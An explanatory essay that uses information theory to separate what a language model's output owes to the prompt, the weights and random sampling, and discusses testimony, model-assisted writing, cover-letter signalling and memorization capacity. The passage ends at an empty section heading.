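# What a language model's output conveys: separating the prompt, the model's own content and random variation

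## Where the content of a language model's output can come from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A person writes a prompt, the program produces an output, and very often the person then passes it on to somebody else, such as a summary for a colleague or a reply to a customer. Here, the *sender* is the person who prompts the model and passes on its output, and the *reader* is the person who receives it. Unlike someone reading an ordinary letter, the reader of a model's output can't assume that the sender knew what was in it, so the reader has reason to ask where the content came from.

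Suppose a woman types this prompt into a language model: "My sister has three days in Portugal and likes old buildings. Name one city and one reason." She forwards the answer, "Évora, for its Roman temple," to her sister. The sister could have worked out from the prompt alone that the suggestion would be a city with something old in it, so that part is *prompt-supplied content*. The link between Évora and the temple is *model-supplied content*, because it isn't in the prompt and comes from the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training. If the sister had never heard of the temple, she has learned something from the output that she couldn't have learned from the prompt. Had the woman run the same prompt again, the answer might have been Porto. Differences like this, which occur even when the prompt and weights stay the same, are *random variation*.

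The sources are mixed even in these five words. The fact about the temple comes from the weights, but the sister received it only because the model picked Évora by chance.

Anyone who sends or receives such texts may ask whether a reader can learn something from an output that its sender did not know, and why what the output conveys differs from what was in the training text. They may also ask how much of a particular output comes from the prompt, the weights and chance. These shares depend on what is being measured (the city or the exact wording, for example), what the reader already expects, and which model is used to represent those expectations.

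*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudumbai and Bell, 2024) describes a language model's output as a function, Y = m(X, W), where m is the model, X is the prompt and W is a sequence of pseudorandom numbers. In this description, these three fully determine the output Y, so its content can only come from them, as long as X includes everything fed to the model, such as instructions a company puts ahead of the user's words and any web page a search tool has fetched. Running the model on the same prompt with every possible W gives the *output distribution*, which is the probability of each text the model could produce for that prompt.

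### How a model produces text

Models process text as *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* says a token is about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a newer tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens. Per-token figures from different models may therefore not be comparable.

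*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a single step with a toy vocabulary of three words, starting from the text "The dog chased". The network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each candidate: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The softmax function then raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program draws one token with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, so an early draw affects everything after it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls this loop *autoregressive*, meaning that each output token becomes part of the next input.

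One standard way to draw a token is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick a random number in that range. A number below 0.659 gives "cat", one from 0.659 to 0.901 gives "ball", and a higher one gives "car". The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. So whether the draw is random depends on the observer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the output of a strong generator is indistinguishable from true randomness for anyone who lacks the seed and has only realistic computing power, which includes practically every reader.

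*Temperature* controls how much the draw can affect the output. The program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.86 (the paper rounds this up to 0.90), while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.50, with "ball" at 0.30 and "car" at 0.19. At temperature 0, the program takes the most probable token, so the function should no longer depend on W.

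In practice outputs still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the total. The paper reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders. Servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks higher. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the open-source serving program SGLang that removes the effect by making the calculation independent of batch size. Where a service lacks such a fix, it makes sense to group this effect with random variation, since it comes from neither the prompt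 nor the weights.

Outside users are also losing the settings that control randomness. Anthropic returns an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, fixes the temperature on kimi-k2.6. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a similar error message from a GPT-5 model. According to another thread there, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, which never guaranteed identical outputs. Someone who wants to know how much random sampling affects such a model's output has to run the prompt many times and compare the results.

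Hidden reasoning adds a complication. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's "thinking" is always on, and by default the response leaves its text out. The program draws the tokens of this unseen text too. By the time the visible answer begins, "Évora" may be close to certain, because a draw somewhere in the reasoning has already settled it. The probability relevant to the sister is the one that adds up over every line of reasoning the model might have produced:

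P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

### How training sets the probabilities

In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a very large body of text and check, at each position, what probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. For the toy model above, the penalty is 0.60 bits if the text continues with "cat" and 3.34 bits if it continues with "car". The average penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*, which *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives as the training objective for next-token prediction. Training lowers this loss through many small changes to the weights.

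*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) describes training as distribution matching: if "ball" comes next in a quarter of the cases, a model does best by giving it a probability of one quarter. Training does not involve picking the most likely token, so several different continuations can all be correct results of training, and a random draw selects among them.

A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. The assistants most people use have also had *post-training*, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative outputs and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they ranked higher. The model's probabilities then no longer estimate how often a text would appear in the world.

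### Measuring surprise in bits

The quantities used to divide an output's content among its sources come from information theory, which the American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon founded. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a text source as choosing symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on the earlier symbols, which is almost exactly how a language model generates text.

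Go back to Portugal and suppose that, for the sender's prompt, the model names Porto with probability 1/2, Lisbon with 1/4, Évora with 1/8 and Coimbra with 1/8. (Shannon used these same four probabilities for a source of four letters.) The *surprisal* of an answer x is

−log₂ p(x)

which comes to 1 bit for Porto, 2 for Lisbon and 3 each for Évora and Coimbra. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. Longer texts need nothing new. By the chain rule, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Surprisals therefore add. If the model, having produced "Évora", offers the temple as the reason nine times out of ten, then the city costs 3 bits and the temple another 0.15.

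*Entropy* is the average surprisal of outputs under the distribution that produced them:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here that is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Trîmbiţaş, 2012), a set of lecture notes, interprets the same number as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out the answer, starting with the most likely city ("Is it Porto?", then "Is it Lisbon?", then "Is it Évora?"). If the four cities were equally likely, the average would be 2, the maximum. If each city is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would lower the entropy to 1.19 bits and a temperature of 2 would raise it to 1.94.

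The surprisal of a single city can be well above or below the average. Over a long text these differences largely cancel, and Mudumbai and Bell argue that the surprisal per token of a long output approaches the average entropy of the distributions from which its tokens were sampled. They warn that the theory supports comparing two models on one text but not two texts under one model, since a bland text from elsewhere can easily have lower surprisal than the model's own writing.

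So far the only expectations in play are the model's. The sister has her own. Say she knows that the answer will be one of these four cities and has no idea which, so that she gives each of them 1/4. *Cross-entropy* is the average surprisal of outputs from one distribution, p, when scored by another, q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

For her every city costs 2 bits, so the average is 2. The excess over the entropy is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

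D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

which is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits. Shannon's codes make the difference tangible. Someone who knows the model's habits can write Porto as 0, Lisbon as 10, Évora as 110 and Coimbra as 111, and will use 1.75 digits per answer on average. The sister, who does not know them, would use two digits every time. The quarter of a digit is the price of her ignorance of the model. It is also what the model's leanings contribute on this one question for this one reader, and the other 1.75 bits of her surprise are chance.

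The 0.25 bits is an average, and the difference for a single answer can be higher or lower. Porto takes one more bit to encode with the sister's probabilities than with the model's, Lisbon takes the same number with both, and Évora takes one bit fewer with hers. A KL divergence is never negative, but the difference for a single output can be, so little can be concluded from one text. The result also depends on the reader. For someone who expects Lisbon half the time, Évora a quarter of the time, and Porto and Coimbra an eighth each, the cross-entropy would be 2.375 bits and the divergence 0.625 bits, with the same model and prompt.

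*Mutual information* also takes the prompt into account. In this example, the sender types one of four equally likely prompts. The probabilities below follow a table in Trîmbiţaş's notes, with cities and prompts added.

| What the sender asked for | Porto | Lisbon | Évora | Coimbra | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old buildings | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 |
| Old buildings, arriving in Lisbon | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 |
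| Any of the four, at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| The city that gave port wine its name | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four prompts mixed | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 |

Without knowing the prompt, an observer faces 1.75 bits of uncertainty about the city. With the prompt in hand the average over the four rows is 1.375. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = 1.75 − 1.375 = 0.375 bits

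This quantity is the same in both directions, so an observer who sees the city also learns 0.375 bits about which prompt the sender used. Shannon described it as "the amount received less the part of this which is due to noise". As with a message sent over a telegraph line, the prompt goes in, sampling adds noise, and the output comes out.

But the comparison leaves out what a reader learns from the model's weights. Shannon's calculation assumes that the receiver knows how the channel behaves, which here means knowing every row of the table. Such a receiver learns something about the prompt and nothing about Portugal. The real sister does not know the rows, and the calculation captures what she learns from the weights only if it includes her own expectations, as the cross-entropy did. Since nobody can write down a person's expectations for every possible sentence, researchers usually use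 another model's probabilities instead. That model is called the *reference model*, and the choice of it affects every figure computed this way.

### What bits leave out

Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Warren Weaver, who wrote an introduction to the theory, says in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

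The number of bits an answer carries depends only on its probability, not on whether it is true or useful. If the model gave a probability of 1/8 to "Coimbra, for its Egyptian pyramid", that answer would carry 3 bits, the same as a correct answer of equal probability. Scarlett (2022), in *Information Measures*, tells students that importance is usually too subjective to quantify and that only the probability of the event matters. A string of random letters would carry more bits than any travel advice. The number of bits also doesn't measure intent. A reader might take Évora, a surprising answer at 3 bits, as a sign of careful thought about her tastes, but the program may just have drawn 0.81 where 0.31 would have given Porto.

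Weaver did add that the engineering side is not necessarily irrelevant to the meaning. The sister can learn from reading about the temple only if she did not already expect to, and bits do measure how strongly she expected it.

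## Whether an output can tell readers more than its sender knew

How informative an output is depends on what the reader wants to know. The 0.375 bits in the Portugal example were information about which prompt the sender had typed, not about Évora itself. The sister may want to know about Évora, or she may want to know whether the woman who forwarded the answer gave any thought to her trip. The same five words can be useful on Évora and nearly worthless as evidence of the woman's thoughts. Much of the disagreement over whether model-written text is worth reading comes from confusing these two questions.

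### The case for reading only the prompt

Clayton Ramsey, a computer scientist who grades students' assignments, argues in the essay *I'd rather read the prompt* that a language model's output has less substance than the prompt. The blog post *the human input is more interesting* quotes this conclusion. Ramsey holds that people should write to communicate their own thoughts, and that a language model has none. On this view, any thought in the output must have come from the person, and the prompt contains it in fewer words. Ramsey considers writing with a model worse than plagiarism, because a plagiarist at least passes on a human's thoughts.

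As a test, Ramsey gave the essay's thesis to Google's Gemini and asked for two more paragraphs. Gemini produced 234 words, which Ramsey judged a lengthy rehash of the prompt. Ramsey cut one sentence from 22 words to six ("Perhaps people do it for efficiency") without losing anything of substance.

Mudumbai and Bell's formula, Y = m(X, W), gives a stronger version of the argument than Ramsey's. Since the random numbers W are only noise, a reader who has the prompt X and can run the model m misses nothing of substance. In a remark quoted in *just posting some prompts*, the newsletter writer Byrne Hobart draws the practical conclusion that people should share the prompt, so that readers can have ChatGPT write the essay with their own interests in mind.

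But Hobart wants to run the prompt, which would be pointless if the prompt already contained all the information in the output. The additional information comes from the model's weights.

Ramsey's opening example has the same feature. It is a composite of the answers students paste in when an assignment asks for the drawbacks of Euler angles, a way of describing a rotation as three successive turns. The answer lists gimbal lock (certain positions where the description breaks down), numerical instability, and the fact that some rotations have more than one description. None of this is in the question. Ramsey already knew all three points and learns nothing about robotics from the answer, but a classmate might learn them. Ramsey wants to find out whether the student knows them, and the answer doesn't show that.

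There are also practical reasons to send the output. TsviBT (2025) also asks for the prompt in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and several commenters refused. They pointed out that the reader may not have access to the same model, that companies keep changing their models, and that a second run may come out differently. Some useful texts also come from long conversations with many corrections, so there is no single prompt to send.

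### The weights as a second source

The facts of the world affect what people write, what people write becomes training text, and the training text sets the weights. This gives a chain:

world → training text → weights → output

Write A for the fact that the reader cares about, D for the training text, θ for the weights and Y for the output. In this chain each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The museum's opening hours, say, can affect the weights only by way of something in the training text. The *data processing inequality* is a theorem about any such chain:

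I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; θ) ≤ I(A; D)

No step can add information about A. The proof takes two lines. The information that D and θ jointly carry about A can be split up in either order:

I(A; D) + I(A; θ | D) = I(A; θ) + I(A; D | θ)

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the training text learns nothing more about the museum from the weights. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(A; θ) is at most I(A; D), and the same reasoning applies to the step from the weights to the output.

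The sender's knowledge does not appear in this bound. But people can include what they know in the prompt, so the full bound is I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X, D), where X is again everything fed to the model. If nothing in X is relevant to A, the output can convey no more about A than the training text contained, which may be much more than the sender knew.

Suppose the sister asks whether a small museum in Évora opens on Mondays. The woman has no idea, so she asks a model and forwards its answer without comment. Before reading it, the sister thinks "open" and "closed" are equally likely, so she is missing 1 bit. Suppose also that the training text is right on questions like this 90% of the time (guidebooks go out of date), that the trained weights favour the text's answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, and that the random draw flips the result 5% of the time. The chance that the weights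 favour the right answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, where the second term covers cases in which two errors cancel out. The chance that the output is right is 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.788. A source that is right with probability p provides 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits about a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Source | Chance of being right | Bits about the museum |
|---|---|---|
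| The sender, when she types the question | 0.50 | 0 |
| Training text | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Weights | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Output | 0.788 | 0.25 |

An output can tell a reader more than its sender knew. If the woman forwards the answer without looking at it, she learns nothing about the museum from it. Her sister still gains a quarter of a bit that the woman did not have, even though the information necessarily shrinks at every step of the chain.

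The figure of a quarter of a bit assumes that the sister knows how often such answers are wrong. If she takes "closed" as certain, she will be wrong about one time in five. The inequality also sets only an upper limit, and training may have kept nothing about the museum. It also doesn't account for the effort of working things out, which matters to readers with limited time.

If ten friends each put the question to the same model and forward its answers to the sister, the ten answers together still can't exceed the ceiling of 0.32 bits because they all came from the same weights, whereas reports from ten friends who had each walked past the museum on a Monday could have settled the question.

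### Information about the sender

Ramsey's argument works much better for a different chain, from the sender's thoughts to the prompt to the output. The data processing inequality applies here too, so the output can't hold more information about the sender's thoughts than the prompt did, and it usually holds less. In the Portugal example there were four equally likely prompts, so a reader would learn 2 bits about what the sender had asked from seeing the prompt, but only 0.375 bits from seeing the city alone. Long outputs often restate the question and so reveal more of it, though still no more than the prompt does.

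The sender's thoughts can affect the final message without going through the prompt if she does something after seeing the output. She may pick one of several outputs, correct the output, or add a line saying that she checked it.

TsviBT's essay is about what a reader loses when the sender does none of this. Suppose two people publish identical texts after following different trains of thought. TsviBT argues that readers should still treat the texts differently, because how to interpret a text, and what to ask its author next, depends on the process that produced it. People can't check most of what others tell them, so they rely on speakers staking some reputation on what they assert. They also remember who has been right about what, ask follow-up questions, and trace claims back to their source. In one of the essay's examples, David thinks that Alice should be ostracized because Carol calls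 her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness where he thought he had two. The sister with ten forwarded answers is in the same position.

TsviBT argues that people shouldn't pass off generated text as written by a person, because doing so gives the reader none of this. TsviBT also responds to excuses a sender might make. If the text contains something surprising that the sender hasn't investigated, they don't know it well enough to post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there was no reason to post it.

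The step about senders who have investigated seems the weakest because, as one commenter replied, many people who understand a subject lack the separate skill of writing readably. The rule against posting what one hasn't investigated is also too strict for labelled text. A sender can honestly write "I asked a model and haven't checked" above the answer about the museum, and the answer still gives readers the quarter of a bit.

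Other commenters objected that they mostly read to find out about the world and care little about the author's state of mind. One of them gave two examples that explain the issue better than the essay does. The first is a post consisting of a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The second is a collection of accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If it turns out that a model wrote both, the number is worth as much as before because readers can check it, while the accounts are worth nothing because readers were relying on the word of veterans who didn't exist.

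Someone else remarked that nearly the same complaint would apply to a hired ghostwriter. That seems right, so the argument does not depend on whether models have minds. Another commenter said directly that even if models do have minds, the text is still not the sender's testimony.

Philosophers who study testimony have mostly reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the common view that only persons can testify. First, a testifier must intend to convey something. Second, others must be able to hold the testifier responsible for getting it right. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives a false result, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Third, a testifier must be someone who can be trusted and can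 betray that trust, which a collapsing bridge can't do.

Definitions of testimony are less settled than the verdict that chatbots don't give it. On Jennifer Lackey's account, an act of communication can be testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or if others reasonably take it as doing so. A chatbot's answer would seem to meet the second condition easily, but Lackey excludes chatbots by separately requiring that the source be a person, with desires and motives. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making a statement but are not. She adds that a passenger who discovers this has no less reason to believe the train times.

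Fricker's railway case depends on a difference between two kinds of meaning. Dark clouds mean rain whether or not anyone intends them to, whereas a speaker who warns of rain means something by it. On the account based on the data processing inequality, a model's output has at least the kind of meaning that clouds have, since it is correlated with facts through the training text. Unlike clouds and thermometer readings, it consists of sentences, so Freiman does not class it with instruments either. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states a proposition, that the system generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that people perceive as similar to what a human would produce.

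Read strictly, this leaves out the case of the two sisters. A human was directly involved, because the woman forwarded the answer. But if she didn't read it, she wasn't asserting it, so it isn't her testimony. Forwarded output fits none of the categories until somebody vouches for it, and then it becomes ordinary human testimony with an unusual source.

### What people's essays say when a model helps

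Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Afterwards, they divided the 55 by how much of their text they had generated with the model, based on both the participants' own reports and their conversation logs. The 28 who had generated less than 40% formed one group, and the other 27 were classed as heavy users.

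A second model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who had no model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without a model. Lighter users' ratings and the content of their essays were similar to those of people without a model.

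A neutral essay by someone who has a view about money fails readers who want to know that view. But the trial doesn't quite establish that participants with views produced neutral essays. It randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may be the ones who let it write the essay. The trial also compared groups of essays, rather than comparing each essay with its writer's opinion.

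The paper's other experiment avoids self-selection by holding the draft fixed. It uses 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three models and compared their revisions with the students'. The students made small changes of meaning in various directions, while the models made larger ones, mostly in a shared direction. The models changed the meaning considerably even when instructed only to fix the grammar.

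A student concluded that since the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, returned a sentence saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and America is therefore not ready. The edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the premise, so the conclusion no longer follows. It would mislead readers about what the student believed, which was clear from the draft in the prompt. The data processing inequality allows for this loss of information along the chain from the sender's thoughts to the output.

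### Cover letters

An employer reads a cover letter mainly to learn about the applicant, since the employer already knows what the job involves. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that something with no value of its own can carry such information only if it takes effort or money to produce, and takes less for the people the employer is looking for. A letter that engages with the details of a job takes time to write. If able applicants find it easier or more worthwhile to spend that time, they will send such letters more often than other applicants.

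Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether this still works. Their data cover about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score written proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. From late March 2024 onwards, the equivalent reduction was $14.85.

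Employers had good reason to care less about tailoring. In the earlier period, hired workers with better-tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period that relationship disappeared (the coefficient fell from 0.0174 to −0.0001, though the later estimate rests on only 1,659 hires). The time a worker spent on the application predicted a good result in both periods. So workers still differed as before, but a well-tailored proposal no longer indicated time spent. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower on tailoring.

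The letters' scores were more spread out in the later period, with a standard deviation of 4.63 against 2.96. Employers saw more variety among proposals than before but learned less about the worker from each one. High entropy in a set of messages does not guarantee that they are informative about any given thing.

Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before language models arrived, a proposal's score had a correlation of 0.55 with the worker's ability. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of ρ corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so each proposal's score carried 0.26 bits of information about ability. They then simulate a market in which the score carries no such information. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These changes come from a model fitted to the earlier data and have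 not been observed.

ChatGPT also changed the coding jobs themselves, so comparing two periods leaves room for other explanations. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, study the weeks around 19 April 2023, when Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool without notice and only for workers on certain paid plans. They measure tailoring by shared keywords and find that, across 5.8 million bids, the link between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%. The drop was about 70% for letters written with the tool and about 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT on their own. But employers could not see who had used the tool, so an applicant who had spent half an hour on a letter would have lost out too.

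Employers compensated by giving 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score when deciding whom to contact, which helps people with a record on the site and hurts newcomers. Cui and colleagues find no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the following five months. That is some reason for caution about the simulated 19% and 14%, although the simulation removes the signal completely and the real market had lost about half of it.

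Neither of these studies can observe a worker's true ability. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran an experiment in which they knew which writers had experience in the field they were writing about. The 343 participants wrote job applications or business pitches in a field where they had experience and in one where they didn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available to improve the text. Then 801 evaluators, who knew whether ChatGPT had been available, estimated the chance that each writer had real experience.

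Their theory explains why the result could have gone either way. The quality of a pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, any boost the writer gets from the model, and noise. Effort is the same for everyone in equilibrium, so it drops out. The evaluator's average squared error is then (1 − ρ²)σ², where σ² is the variance of expertise and ρ is its correlation with the quality of the pitch. If expertise and noise both have variance 1, then without a model ρ² is 1/2 and the error is 0.5. A boost that also has variance 1 but is unrelated to expertise acts as more noise and raises the error to 0.67. But if experts get much more out of the model than others do, with a covariance of 0.8 between boost and expertise, the error falls to 0.30, because the model widens the gap in quality between experts' pitches and other people's.

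In the experiment, access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The effect is modest and somewhat fragile. The plain squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the larger figures come from measures that use logarithms or the evaluators' uncertainty. The ChatGPT versions were also always second drafts. On average, evaluators put the chance that a writer had real experience at 45% with or without ChatGPT. But when writers had used it, evaluators were worse at telling which ones had experience, and they were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for a background check or market research.

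Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and there is some evidence that evaluators judged this group more accurately when ChatGPT was available. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts already knew the English vocabulary of their field and could use it to steer the model. Poor English may have been hiding what these writers knew, and the model partly corrected for it.

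The effect of a model's help also depends on which part of the letter it improves. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring the applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard passages, which recruiters pay less attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using models came to value good human-written letters more.

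Applicants can still convey something about themselves through a generated letter by editing it. On Freelancer.com, most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no change. Cui and colleagues compared letters by the same worker and found that when a worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two thirds of the average chance for letters written with the tool. Some of that difference may arise because people put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them, but in that case the effort was still an accurate sign to the employer that the job suited the applicant.

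## What pretraining keeps and loses from the training text

In the Évora museum example, the training text held 0.53 bits about whether the museum opens on Mondays, and the weights held 0.32. Those figures were only illustrative, but some loss is unavoidable because a model is much smaller than its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, which is over 200 times as much.

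A model retains a detail from its training text only to the extent that retaining it lowers the average surprisal of the next token. Pretraining has no step that stores a text for later use.

### Common patterns and rare details

Learning some things lowers the average loss far more than learning others. If a Portuguese spelling rule saves a tenth of a bit in each of ten million sentences, it saves a million bits in total, and the weights need to store it only once. Learning the closing day of a small museum, which appears on a single web page, saves two or three bits. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that language and reasoning therefore take precedence over unconnected facts when space is limited. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing the proportion of random facts in the training mix abruptly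 changed what the model learned.

When the weights don't keep a detail, the model still has to assign probabilities to the possible continuations. Suppose the training text mentions 100 small museums once each. Of these, 60 close on Mondays, 20 on Tuesdays and 10 on Sundays, and 10 never close. A model that keeps these proportions, but not each museum's closing day, gets the lowest average surprisal by giving the four continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for every museum. That average is 1.57 bits per museum.

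If the sister asks this model about one of the hundred museums, it will give a definite answer, chosen by a random draw. The answer will be right 42% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²). If she began by thinking the four possibilities equally likely, the answer carries 2 bits of surprise for her on average. Of these, 0.43 come from what the model has learned about museums in general and 1.57 from the random draw, so none are about this particular museum.

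### Separating memorization from generalization

For Morris and colleagues, *generalization* is information about the process that produces a kind of text, such as the usual closing days of museums, and *unintended memorization* is information about the particular texts in the training set. Producing a text does not show that the weights contain it. For example, a model whose training set includes the question of what 2¹⁰⁰ is and its 31-digit answer may output the right digits because it memorized them or because it can multiply.

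They tell the two apart by compression. Anyone who has a model can store a text in about as many bits as its surprisal under that model. The amount memorized about a text x is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of such texts:

memorization(x) = log₂ max[p_trained(x), p_ref(x)] − log₂ p_ref(x)

Suppose the reference model gives "Tuesdays" a probability of 0.2 for the museum in Évora and the trained model gives it 0.8. The surprisals are 2.32 and 0.32 bits, so the trained model has memorized 2 bits. If the trained model had given "Tuesdays" only 0.1, the formula would return zero.

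### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on sequences of random tokens. They drew each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries exactly 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. These sequences have no pattern from which a model could generalize, so any drop in surprisal must be memorization. They trained small models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, using the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, on larger and larger sets. Models with enough capacity memorized the small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off.

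The models' storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 of the random sequences. Most experiments used 16 bits of precision for each parameter. Using 32 bits raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used almost none of the added precision to store data.

The figure is a lower bound because training may not find the best possible weights. It also depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar random-data test to another family of small models and found 0.78 bits.

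Even 3.6 bits leaves very little room for ordinary text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average surprisal of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits, when a language model scores human text. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens contain about 55 trillion bits that a model can't predict from general patterns. Eight billion parameters could hold 29 billion, or about one bit in 1,900. (This extrapolates from models hundreds of times smaller, so only the rough size of the ratio means much.)

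The team then switched to real web text without duplicates. They measured memorization against a reference model of the same size trained on the whole collection, and found that memorization per text fell as the training set grew. Predictions on new text got worse as the set approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues theorize that a model with no room left for individual texts has to share information between them, which leads to generalization.

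Researchers gave models the first half of a 64-token passage and checked whether the output matched the second half. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. Models trained on large sets completed training passages about as often as passages from outside the training set, so the remaining successes occurred because the passages were predictable. Real training sets contain duplicates, which is one reason tests for copied passages need their own methods.

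Larger models provide some evidence too. Morris and colleagues used a model's capacity and the size of its training set to predict how well someone could tell, from a text's surprisal, whether it had been in the training set. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 171 million training sequences, they predicted a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, and observed 0.546. The weights held too little information about the average text to show whether the model had been trained on it.

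### Why missing facts come out as guesses

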